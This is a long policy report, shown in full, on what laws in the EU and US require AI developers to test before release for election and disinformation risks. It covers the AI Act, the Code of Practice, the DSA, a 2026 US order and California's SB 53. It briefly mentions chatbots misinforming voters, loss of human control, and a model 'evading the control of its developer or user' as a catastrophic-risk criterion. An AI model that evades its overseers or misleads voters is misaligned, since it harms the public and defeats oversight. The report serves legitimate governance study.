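# Testing generative AI for election and disinformation risks before release: what developers can be required to show

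## What it means to require testing before release

A generative model is an AI model that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Its developer, the organisation that builds and releases it, trains it on very large collections of existing material. People use it to answer questions, draft letters, write software or make pictures, but the same abilities let someone fake a candidate's voice or write a thousand comments, each in a different voter's name. A pre-release testing duty legally requires the developer to assess a model's risks, and usually reduce them, before making it available. Legislators have written such duties to address many dangers, including harm to elections.

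### Models, products and platforms

A developer can release a model in several ways. It may run the model on its own computers and let the public use it through a chat product such as ChatGPT. It may sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its output. Or it may publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy. The method of release determines how much the developer can do about misuse afterward. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) that a developer offering an API keeps considerable control and can usually correct misuse once someone reports it. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

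The model is also separate from the product around it and from the platform that carries its output. A product adds instructions, filters, sometimes a search function, and rules about who may hold an account. A platform is the social network, search engine or messaging service through which material reaches the public. Suppose a campaigner asks an image app for a picture of a locked polling station, then posts it on a social network with a caption claiming that officials have cancelled the vote. Three companies may be involved (the model's developer, the app's maker and the network), but none of their systems produced the false caption. If a voter instead asks a chatbot what time the polls close, a single company may have built both the model and the product, and the answer reaches the voter without passing through a platform.

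### The wording of Article 28b

The most ambitious text of this kind came from the European Parliament in June 2023, as an amendment to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, did not require testing of foundation models. It followed European product-safety law and classified AI by use. According to Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission expected strict rules to reach 5 to 15% of applications, and asked suppliers of underlying models only to cooperate with the companies that built on them. That method suits products with a narrow purpose to test against, such as toasters. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that it cannot work for a model with countless possible purposes, many of which its developer never foresaw.

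National governments tried to close the gap but disagreed about how. Their common position of December 2022, agreed days after ChatGPT appeared, still covered only high-risk uses, and Kutterer points out that a developer could have avoided it by excluding those uses in its terms of service. The Parliament was slower, so it had time to react to ChatGPT before adopting its own position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the legal network GALA (2023).

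Article 28b of that position dealt with "foundation models", defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinct tasks (Drake, Peets and Topol, 2023, *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*). The article applied however a model was released, including under free and open-source licences. Under paragraph 2(a), a developer (a "provider" in EU law) would have had to "demonstrate" that it had identified and reduced any "reasonably foreseeable" risks to the environment, to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and to "democracy and the rule of law". It would have had to do this through suitable design, testing and analysis (European Parliament, 2023, *Texts adopted*). Each element of this requirement imposes a different duty, and each shifts the burden of proof.

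Identifying risks means drawing up a list. According to the OECD essay, developers can do this even for a model with no fixed purpose, because they already know some of its weak points. OpenAI knew, for example, that the training data for its GPT-4 model leaned towards English, the language of over 60% of websites. A voter who asks in Latvian how to register might well get a worse answer. If developers only had to identify risks, they would comply by producing the list, and a critic would have to prove that something was missing.

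Reduction means the developer must act on the risks it has listed, but the article did not specify how far it had to reduce them. A developer that halved its model's rate of false answers about polling dates would have reduced the risk. An authority that thought this was too little would have had to base its case on the "state of the art", which the article required developers to take into account.

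The requirement depends mostly on the word "demonstrate", which has a weak and a strong reading. Under the weak reading, the developer must have the evidence on file, and an authority that doubts it must find the fault. Under the strong reading, the developer must first convince somebody else, so any remaining doubt counts against release. The rest of Article 28b supports the weak reading. It left developers to ensure their own compliance, mentioned independent experts only as one example of an appropriate method, and gave no authority an approval role. The accompanying recital 60h attributed this to a lack of expertise in assessing such models and to outside audit methods that were still being developed. Developers did have to keep their technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years, but the record-keeping clause refers to the documentation written for downstream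 companies and does not mention the risk evidence under 2(a).

A foreseeable risk is a harm that a competent developer could anticipate from the model's intended use or likely misuse. Article 28b did not specify who had to prove that a risk was foreseeable, so after a scandal the developer and the authority would both have argued the point with hindsight. The Parliament accepted, in a recital on high-risk systems in the same text, that organisations deploying a system are better placed than its developer to see how people will actually use it, and may find risks the developer missed.

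The article's first paragraph required a model to comply before it went on the market. Paragraph 2(a) covered risks "prior and throughout development", so testing only in the final week would not have been enough. It also required developers to document the risks they could not remove, usually called residual risks. The article did not prohibit releasing a model with documented residual risks, however large. Under this part of the duty, a developer could have documented that its model still wrote convincing false news reports and released it without proving that the danger was acceptable.

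### Four forms of duty

A pre-release duty can be light or heavy, depending mainly on who judges the evidence.

| Form | What the developer does before release | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Describes the model, its limits and the developer's own rules | Outsiders must show that the developer broke its published terms |
| Self-assessment with records | Tests the model, judges the results and keeps a file | The developer must produce evidence; the authority must find fault with it |
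| Independent evaluation | Has an outside person or body test the model or review its own tests | The developer must satisfy the evaluator, who may have no power to stop release |
| Preclearance | Submits evidence and waits for approval | The developer must persuade an authority, and without approval there is no release |

Proposals in the late 2023 negotiations over the AI Act covered nearly the whole range of requirements. France, Germany and Italy wanted the lightest. Their joint paper, reported in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe how a model works and what it can and cannot do. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first.

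Article 28b called for developers to assess their own models and keep records. Ordinary product safety rules work similarly. A toy manufacturer checks its own product against the rules, declares that it conforms and sells it, and inspectors may check it later.

The Ada Lovelace Institute thought this too weak and asked for independent evaluation. It distinguished between a developer's own assessment, an audit by a firm the developer hires, and an audit by an accredited or governmental body, and said the third type has consistently proved better. The studies it cited for this concern financial auditing and how competition for customers corrupts business practice, so applying them to AI is an inference, though a plausible one. The OECD essay raised practical difficulties, including trade secrets and a shortage of people able to do the work.

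Medicines are the standard example of preclearance. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, has accepted its evidence that the drug is safe and works. The Ada Lovelace Institute drew on this model. It wanted developers to bear the burden of proof before wide distribution, and then to begin with a staged release to limited groups of users. Serious problems during that stage could postpone or block the full launch. That is close to preclearance, which a US order rules out. The comparison with medicines is limited, because a drug trial measures a defined outcome in patients with a defined illness, and there is no agreed equivalent for an electorate.

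The talks stalled on 10 November 2023 because the three governments objected. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, a tiered approach broke the deadlock, and negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December. Developers of all general-purpose AI models, the term that replaced foundation models, would have documentation and copyright duties. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class, would have heavier duties. The deal presumed that this class included any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Parliament's announcement of the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the heavier duties: evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and carrying out adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Until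 official standards existed, developers could rely on codes of practice to comply.

The duty to evaluate and mitigate survived, but only for a small group of models, whereas Article 28b had covered all foundation models. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, which is about half right on testing. The head of the business group DigitalEurope, quoted in Sawt Beirut International's *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*, still complained that the late addition of rules for foundation models had overturned an approach based on uses. The adopted Act keeps the tiers, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

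### Disinformation and risk to democratic processes

The European Commission's *Online disinformation* defines disinformation as false or misleading content that is spread to deceive or to gain money or political advantage, and that may harm the public. Misinformation is such content shared without intent to harm, though it can still do damage. An earlier EU definition of disinformation, quoted in the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Europe and Disinformation*, excluded reporting errors, satire and clearly identified partisan news.

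Disinformation differs from misinformation in the intention to deceive, which is difficult to test for in a model. EDMO's *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024) acknowledges that even with published material, telling deliberate from inadvertent deception is often hard and sometimes impossible. (EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, brings together fact-checkers and researchers.) A pre-release test involves no publication and no real user. A tester can measure whether an answer is false, or whether the model complies with a request that openly states a plan to deceive. But the same paragraph about a candidate's voting record can be a mistake or disinformation, depending on the intention of the person using it.

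"Risk to democratic processes" is even vaguer. *Recital 110* of the adopted Act counts foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes among the systemic risks, but does not say what those effects would be. It mentions the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" separately. A sensible reading includes harm to the vote itself, such as wrong polling dates that keep people at home, and harm to the debate before it, such as a forged recording of a candidate. It should also include damage to public confidence in the count, which false claims can cause after voting ends.

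### The case for testing early, and the case against

Testing before release matters because harm to an election is hard to undo. A forged recording that circulates two days before polling may be exposed within the week, but by then people have voted. Courts in some countries can annul a result, but they would need to know that the forgery mattered. Correction is harder still when a model spreads quickly and widely. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that ChatGPT reached 100 million users while still in what its developer treated as a test phase. An error in a foundation model can also pass into every application built on it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it no longer controls every copy after release.

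The main argument against requiring tests before release is that harm depends on how people use a model, which the developer does not control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They give the example of a phishing email, which reads like any other email because the malicious content is on the linked web page, and the model has no access to that page. The same problem arises with disinformation. A propagandist could have a model that refuses every request for a falsehood summarise true news stories accurately, then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media did 50 times more than false material to increase vaccine hesitancy. The ratio may be quite different for votes, but the finding shows that a test for false output can miss much of the problem.

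They conclude that most defences belong outside the model, for instance in social networks' systems for detecting fake accounts. They also conclude that assessments should look at a model's marginal effect, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Finally, they want outsiders to lead red-teaming, because a developer that discovers a misuse it cannot prevent would have to admit that it knew of the misuse when it released the model. Article 28b would have required this admission in the record of residual risks, but it would have let the developer decide how hard to look for such risks.

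A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but objects to the blanket claim, arguing that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe the same division from the perspective of traditional engineering. Engineers assess a self-driving car against particular roads, speed limits and weather, which is "downstream" safety, whereas work on large language models has mostly been "upstream", on what a model can do in any setting.

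For elections, the objection to required testing is strongest when a person uses ordinary output to deceive, as with the picture of the locked polling station. No test of the image model would have revealed the caption. The objection has little force when the model itself misinforms a voter. AI Snake Oil treats that case as a separate problem, for which studying models does make sense, and cites an investigation by the AI Democracy Projects in which most models had high rates of incorrect answers to questions about the election. A developer can ask its model such questions before release and can be asked to show the results.

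## Duties in the European Union

Two EU laws can require a company to examine risks to elections before a release. The AI Act applies to developers of the most capable models, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to companies that run platforms and search engines with very large audiences. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now falls under both. The developer of a small voice-cloning model may have neither duty, even though its product is well suited to faking a candidate's voice.

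### Which models the AI Act covers

Article 51 of the AI Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it is at least as capable as the leading models. The Act uses training compute as a stand-in for capability, and presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

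Training computation is a rough guide to election risk, because a model that produces only images or speech can make convincing forgeries with far less of it than a leading language model uses. Steptoe reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, treats a model as general-purpose from 10^23 operations if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. A developer whose model falls between the two has documentation and copyright duties but need not test for systemic risks unless the Commission designates the model as posing them.

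The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter worried that the threshold would cover too many models. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. Estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. Narrowing the rules in this way makes sense for dangers that only the most advanced models pose, but less sense for election propaganda, which a capable but unexceptional model can also write.

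### What Article 55 requires

Developers in the systemic-risk class must evaluate their models using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", as reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. These provisions set no deadline, but under recital 114 of the Act, developers should evaluate a model especially before it first goes on the market.

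The Parliament's Article 28b required developers to "demonstrate" that they had identified and reduced risks. The main duties in Article 55 use "perform", "assess" and "mitigate" instead, so developers must do the work, but the duties don't specify who must be convinced by it. The word "demonstrate" still appears in the article's second paragraph, on how developers show compliance, through a code of practice or by other means.

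These duties cover election risks only if those risks meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out beside the duties. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on a model. The definition does not mention democracy, but recital 110 refers to democratic processes and false content. Courts can use a recital to interpret a law, but it does not create a duty of its own.

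The words "specific to" in Article 3(65) can be read narrowly or widely. On a narrow reading, they cover only dangers that arise from the most advanced capabilities. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date would then fall outside the definition, since weaker models make the same mistake, probably more often. A wider reading can draw on recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach". An ordinary error repeated to tens of millions of voters would then count because of its reach. The article's wording favours the narrow reading, because reach matters only once a risk is already specific to high-impact capabilities. But on that reading it is unclear why legislators listed the spread of false content, which hardly requires an advanced model.

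### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to carry out an assessment, which the AI Act does not do. Developers can choose whether to sign the code.

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company will assess risks and decide which ones it can accept. The framework must state when the company will run lighter tests during development, who is responsible for each risk, and whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on release decisions. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. The AI Office may therefore have a new framework for only about a week before the model is released.

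Next, the company identifies the model's risks. It must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other possible risks, drawing on examples in Appendix 1.1 that include "democratic processes" and "false content". It then examines the nature and sources of each of these and decides which are systemic.

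For every risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios describing how the harm might happen. For example, a foreign agency might use the model to hold thousands of private conversations with undecided voters. The scenarios determine what the company tests and how hard its testers have to try, but the Code calls only for an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, with no minimum.

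The Code sets stricter rules for the evaluation itself. Testers must be as skilled as the people who would misuse the model in the scenario, so a test of a state-run influence campaign cannot rely on a few simple requests typed into a chat window. Where appropriate, testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough testing time for most risks and methods. Results must also have external validity, meaning they are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Independent evaluators must run tests too, unless the company searches properly and finds nobody qualified, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

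That last exception could matter for elections. An earlier model can serve as the safe reference if it was on the market before the Code was published, the company knows enough about it, and the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of the particular risk, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. It must also raise no materially different risk scenarios. If the older model was already good at political persuasion and nobody had measured this well, the new model could be treated as safe despite having the same ability.

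The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Under the Code, it can express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", a matrix combining "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A euro figure would mean little for a misled electorate, so companies will probably estimate election harm in words.

Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. For each compulsory risk, it must have defined measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A developer might set a tier at the point where its model changes voters' opinions more than a trained human campaigner does. The company must also allow a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that users might get around. The company decides what level of risk is unacceptable, but if a risk reaches that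 level, it may not proceed until it has added protections and repeated the assessment. This is stricter than Article 28b, which would have allowed release with any residual risk as long as the developer documented it.

The company must justify its decision to release the model in a Model Report, which is due to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report also lists conditions that would undermine the justification and gives the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim report that contains the justification. The interim report need not include the test results, so a model released three weeks before an election could be in use for the rest of the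 campaign before the AI Office sees them.

### What counts as harmful manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risks that come from "enabling" the distortion of what people believe or do. The distortion must be "strategic", must target "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and must work through deception, persuasion or messages tailored to individuals. This includes significantly enhancing a model's capabilities for any of these methods, particularly in conversations over several turns and where people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it. The Code adds that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, including by exploiting people's protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion.

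In some respects this is wider than disinformation. It does not require a false statement, so it can include a propagandist who uses a model to arrange accurate news stories misleadingly. The word "enabling" also means that it is enough for the model to give a person the means to manipulate others.

In other respects, the Code's wording is too narrow for elections. "Strategic" implies a purpose, which excludes honest mistakes. "Large populations" fits local contests poorly, since a few hundred misled voters can decide a council seat. Officials who run a count could qualify as high-stakes decision-makers, but the Code does not define the term.

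| Election harm | Where it falls in the Code | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot covertly changes many voters' opinions over long conversations | Harmful manipulation | Always assess it, set measurable tiers, and release only if the risk is acceptable |
| A campaign sends millions of voters falsehoods tailored to each of them | Harmful manipulation | The same |
| A chatbot mistakenly gives voters the wrong polling date | Wider list: false content, democratic processes | Consider it, and assess it fully only if the developer finds it systemic |
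| Someone uses a model to deceive a few hundred voters in a local race | Probably only the wider list: democratic processes | The same |

To classify a risk from the wider list as systemic, a developer must decide that it has the characteristics set out in Article 3(65), including being specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code lists a model's tendency to "hallucinate" or produce misinformation among the possible sources of systemic risk, which gives developers a good basis for testing whether a model gives wrong polling dates. But a developer could decline to test for this on the grounds that the error has nothing to do with advanced capabilities, and the AI Office would then have to dispute that reading of the definition before it could address the test itself.

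If the developer finds the risk systemic, nearly all the later steps also apply to that risk. The main difference is that the developer may use other acceptance criteria where capability tiers are unsuitable. For false voting information, an error rate would make more sense than a capability tier.

### The dispute over the list

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, required signatories to assess a short list of risks and put others, including risks to democratic processes, on a second list for possible consideration. That month, members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected in a letter to the Commission. They argued that legislators had intended the assessment of risks to democracy and fundamental rights to be mandatory, that the draft made it optional, and that a voluntary code should not narrow a law.

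Industry wanted a narrower list, and there is a serious case for one. The definition in Article 3(65) limits systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities, and the chairs of the safety chapter called this limit "the core component" of the definition. A long list of vague risks could also produce a long report with little evidence, because testers can check whether a model finds a flaw in software but have no comparable test for whether it weakens a democracy.

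The July 2025 text kept four compulsory risks and strengthened the status of the others. Signatories "will draw upon" the examples in Appendix 1.1 when they compile their own list, and must describe that process in the Model Report. The lawmakers therefore secured a duty to consider risks to democratic processes, but developers must test for them only if they conclude that the model poses a systemic risk of that kind. The lawmakers' letter was right about this gap, though the compulsory risk of harmful manipulation partly fills it because it covers deliberate attempts to mislead an electorate.

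### Signatories and other developers

In summer 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant to this report. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

A developer that refuses to sign the code still has these duties. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. This puts more of the burden of proof on a non-signatory, which must first show that its own method is good enough, while a signatory can point to an agreed method and show that it followed the steps.

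Signing the Code does not guarantee that a developer has complied with the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law amending the Act, states in a recital that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". European standards do grant one for the duties they cover. A signatory may rely on the Code to show compliance, but the AI Office can still find that the developer's election testing fell short.

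### Systems built to influence voters

The AI Act separately lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or people's voting behaviour as high-risk, in Annex III. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, suppliers must manage its risks, but the 2026 amendments postponed these rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026), the draft judges a system by the intention behind it, so no one has to prove that it affected how people voted. This test also excludes most chatbots, because their developers do not offer them as campaign tools.

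The draft excludes general-purpose systems that "offer sufficient safeguards against a use influencing electoral processes". This implies that a general-purpose chatbot without such safeguards might count as high-risk, and that suppliers might have to show that their safeguards work. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* expected the Commission to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. If the exclusion survives, its scope will depend largely on what counts as "sufficient".

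### Risk assessment under the Digital Services Act

The DSA explicitly requires companies to assess risks to elections, whereas the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models do not mention elections. Under Article 34 of the DSA, very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, must assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Both articles apply whether or not a risk is specific to advanced AI, so a wrong polling date is as relevant as a sophisticated persuasion campaign.

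The companies must carry out the assessment every year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks identified. The second requirement makes Article 34 a pre-release duty. An image generator added to a social network shortly before an election would probably qualify. The law does not define "critical impact", and the company makes the first judgement.

For chatbots, it is harder to decide what counts as a new function. Developers often replace the model behind a chatbot without changing how the product looks to users. If a new model counts, Article 34 requires an election assessment before every major model launch. If it does not, the company may not have to assess the change until its next annual review, which could come after an election.

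### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties this designation brings, including those on electoral processes (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the EU. Its total audience there is larger, since many people use the chat function, which does not necessarily search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging.

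The designation clearly covers ChatGPT when it searches the web to tell a voter where to vote. It is less clear whether it covers a request to write 500 letters attacking a candidate, which the model can do without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function among the "related systems" that Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess. Even if that argument fails, they think the assessment can still examine how the model's training and design affect the information it gives people. Their reading is reasonable, since the same model handles both requests, but the Commission has not yet settled the point.

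The designation applies to a service, so it does not by itself cover products that other companies build with OpenAI's models through an API. It also does not cover rival chatbots that the Commission has not designated, or models that people download and run themselves.

According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties are the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system that is part of a very large platform or search engine, or qualifies as one. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Under the same recital, however, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI gave the Commission revealing election tests under the DSA, the AI Office would therefore need OpenAI's consent to use them in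 an AI Act case.

### The election guidelines

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) are the most specific EU text on testing generative AI for election risks, but they only make recommendations. They advise very large platforms and search engines whose services can create misleading AI content to run and document red-teaming "with a particular focus on electoral processes" before releasing a generative system to the public. They also recommend using both internal staff and outside experts for this testing, and then releasing the system in stages.

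The guidelines cover both forgery and unintended errors. They recommend that companies set performance measures, including the factual accuracy of answers to election questions, and monitor them continuously. Companies should base such answers on reliable sources, such as official information from electoral authorities, and warn users that the system may be wrong. They should also use filters to block requests that break their election rules. These recommendations apply only as far as technically feasible. The guidelines also recommend marking AI-generated content. *Recital 120*, a part of the AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, links such marking to platforms' duty to address risks to democratic processes.

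A company can choose a different approach, but must then prove to the Commission that its measures are equally effective, according to a Commission press release quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. If the Commission doubts this, it can ask for more information or open proceedings. The recommendations therefore have some force, but they do not specify how many questions to ask, in which languages, or what error rate is too high. A company could hold a two-day red-teaming exercise in English, document it carefully, and claim to have followed the advice on testing. The Commission's best reply would be that it also recommends measures suited to the local language and electoral context.

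The guidelines recommend putting protections in place one to six months before an electoral period, depending on the risk. France elects a president in April 2027, only about three months after ChatGPT's duties begin. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron urged the Commission to update the guidelines, with stricter controls on platforms' algorithms and a larger role for member states (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026, *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance*).

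The Commission opened a consultation on a draft revision of its election guidelines on 10 November 2026, with comments due by 23 November. Its *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* lists the revision's aims as deterring information manipulation, making recommender systems safer, adapting to new developments in AI and protecting candidates better. The announcement does not mention any new test for generative models. The 2024 recommendations on red-teaming remain the reference until the Commission adopts a replacement.

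### When a company skips the assessment

The Commission has already enforced the duty to assess a function's risks before launch, though not in a case about elections. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app launched in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks before launch, especially the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards scheme within days. In August 2024 the Commission made TikTok's commitment to withdraw the scheme permanently from the EU legally binding and closed the case without finding that TikTok had broken the law.

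The case shows that the Commission can act quickly when a risk assessment is missing. It did not have to prove that anyone had become addicted, because the suspected breach was the failure to assess the risk. This would help considerably in an election case, where proving that a chatbot changed the result may be impossible. But it is easier to show that an assessment is missing than that it is inadequate. The textbook chapter *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* describes the Commission's proceedings of 17 December 2024 against TikTok, which concern elections and whether the company properly assessed and mitigated the risks.

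In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X after people used Grok, the generative AI chatbot that xAI developed and built into X, to make sexualised images of real people. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X should have assessed Grok's functions before deploying them. Opening proceedings means only that the Commission suspects a breach. If it finds one on this point, the same reasoning would apply to a platform that introduced a chatbot without assessing its effect on elections.

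Legislators responded to intimate images made without consent with a much firmer rule than any they have written for elections. The July 2026 amendments prohibit suppliers from putting a system on the market if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. The ban would cover a fake intimate image of a candidate but not a fake recording of the same candidate admitting to fraud.

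## Duties in the United States, China and Australia

No US federal law requires developers to test how a model might affect an election before releasing it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, but these deal with mass casualties and very large property losses. China makes companies test public chatbots for political content and sets numerical pass marks. Australia has proposed legislation on AI standards but does not yet require testing for election risks. The lack of a US requirement is partly the lawmakers' choice, but the First Amendment also limits what a government can make companies say about disinformation.

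### The federal order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, mostly concerns computer security. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

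The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government select these partners together. The public launch may come later still.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use this order to make a developer wait for approval. The clause does not stop Congress from creating such a requirement by statute.

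The order does not mention elections or disinformation. Its benchmark tests hacking ability, so it might show whether a model could break into the computers that hold a voter register, but not whether a chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date or helps someone forge a candidate's confession.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework tests the hacking capabilities of advanced American models.

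Most other known details come from people briefed at White House meetings, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government would limit which employees can use a model and keep detailed logs of access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release, which would make the results more informative because late changes can alter a model's behaviour.

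The framework excludes open models, whose weights are published. This is a large exclusion for elections, because a propagandist who wants to avoid a company's filters and account checks has good reason to run an open model on private hardware. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems also appear likely to fall outside the framework.

None of the reported contents concerns elections. The definition is vague enough that an official could argue that foreign interference in a vote is a national security risk, but there is no public evidence that the government tests for that risk.

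The White House had not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The order does not require publication. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

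Some lawyers doubt that the framework will stay voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects that if most large developers take part, the others may face informal pressure to join, and participation could become the accepted standard of care. The firm also points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, because the criteria are classified. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

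Secrecy would be a more serious problem if the framework covered political content. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration has used regulatory power to play companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI companies. A government running for re-election could use unpublished election tests to favour developers whose models describe it positively. Adding elections to the present framework might therefore do more harm than leaving them out, unless the government also published the test questions and results.

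### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US state law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

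Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has two parts in the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

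- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

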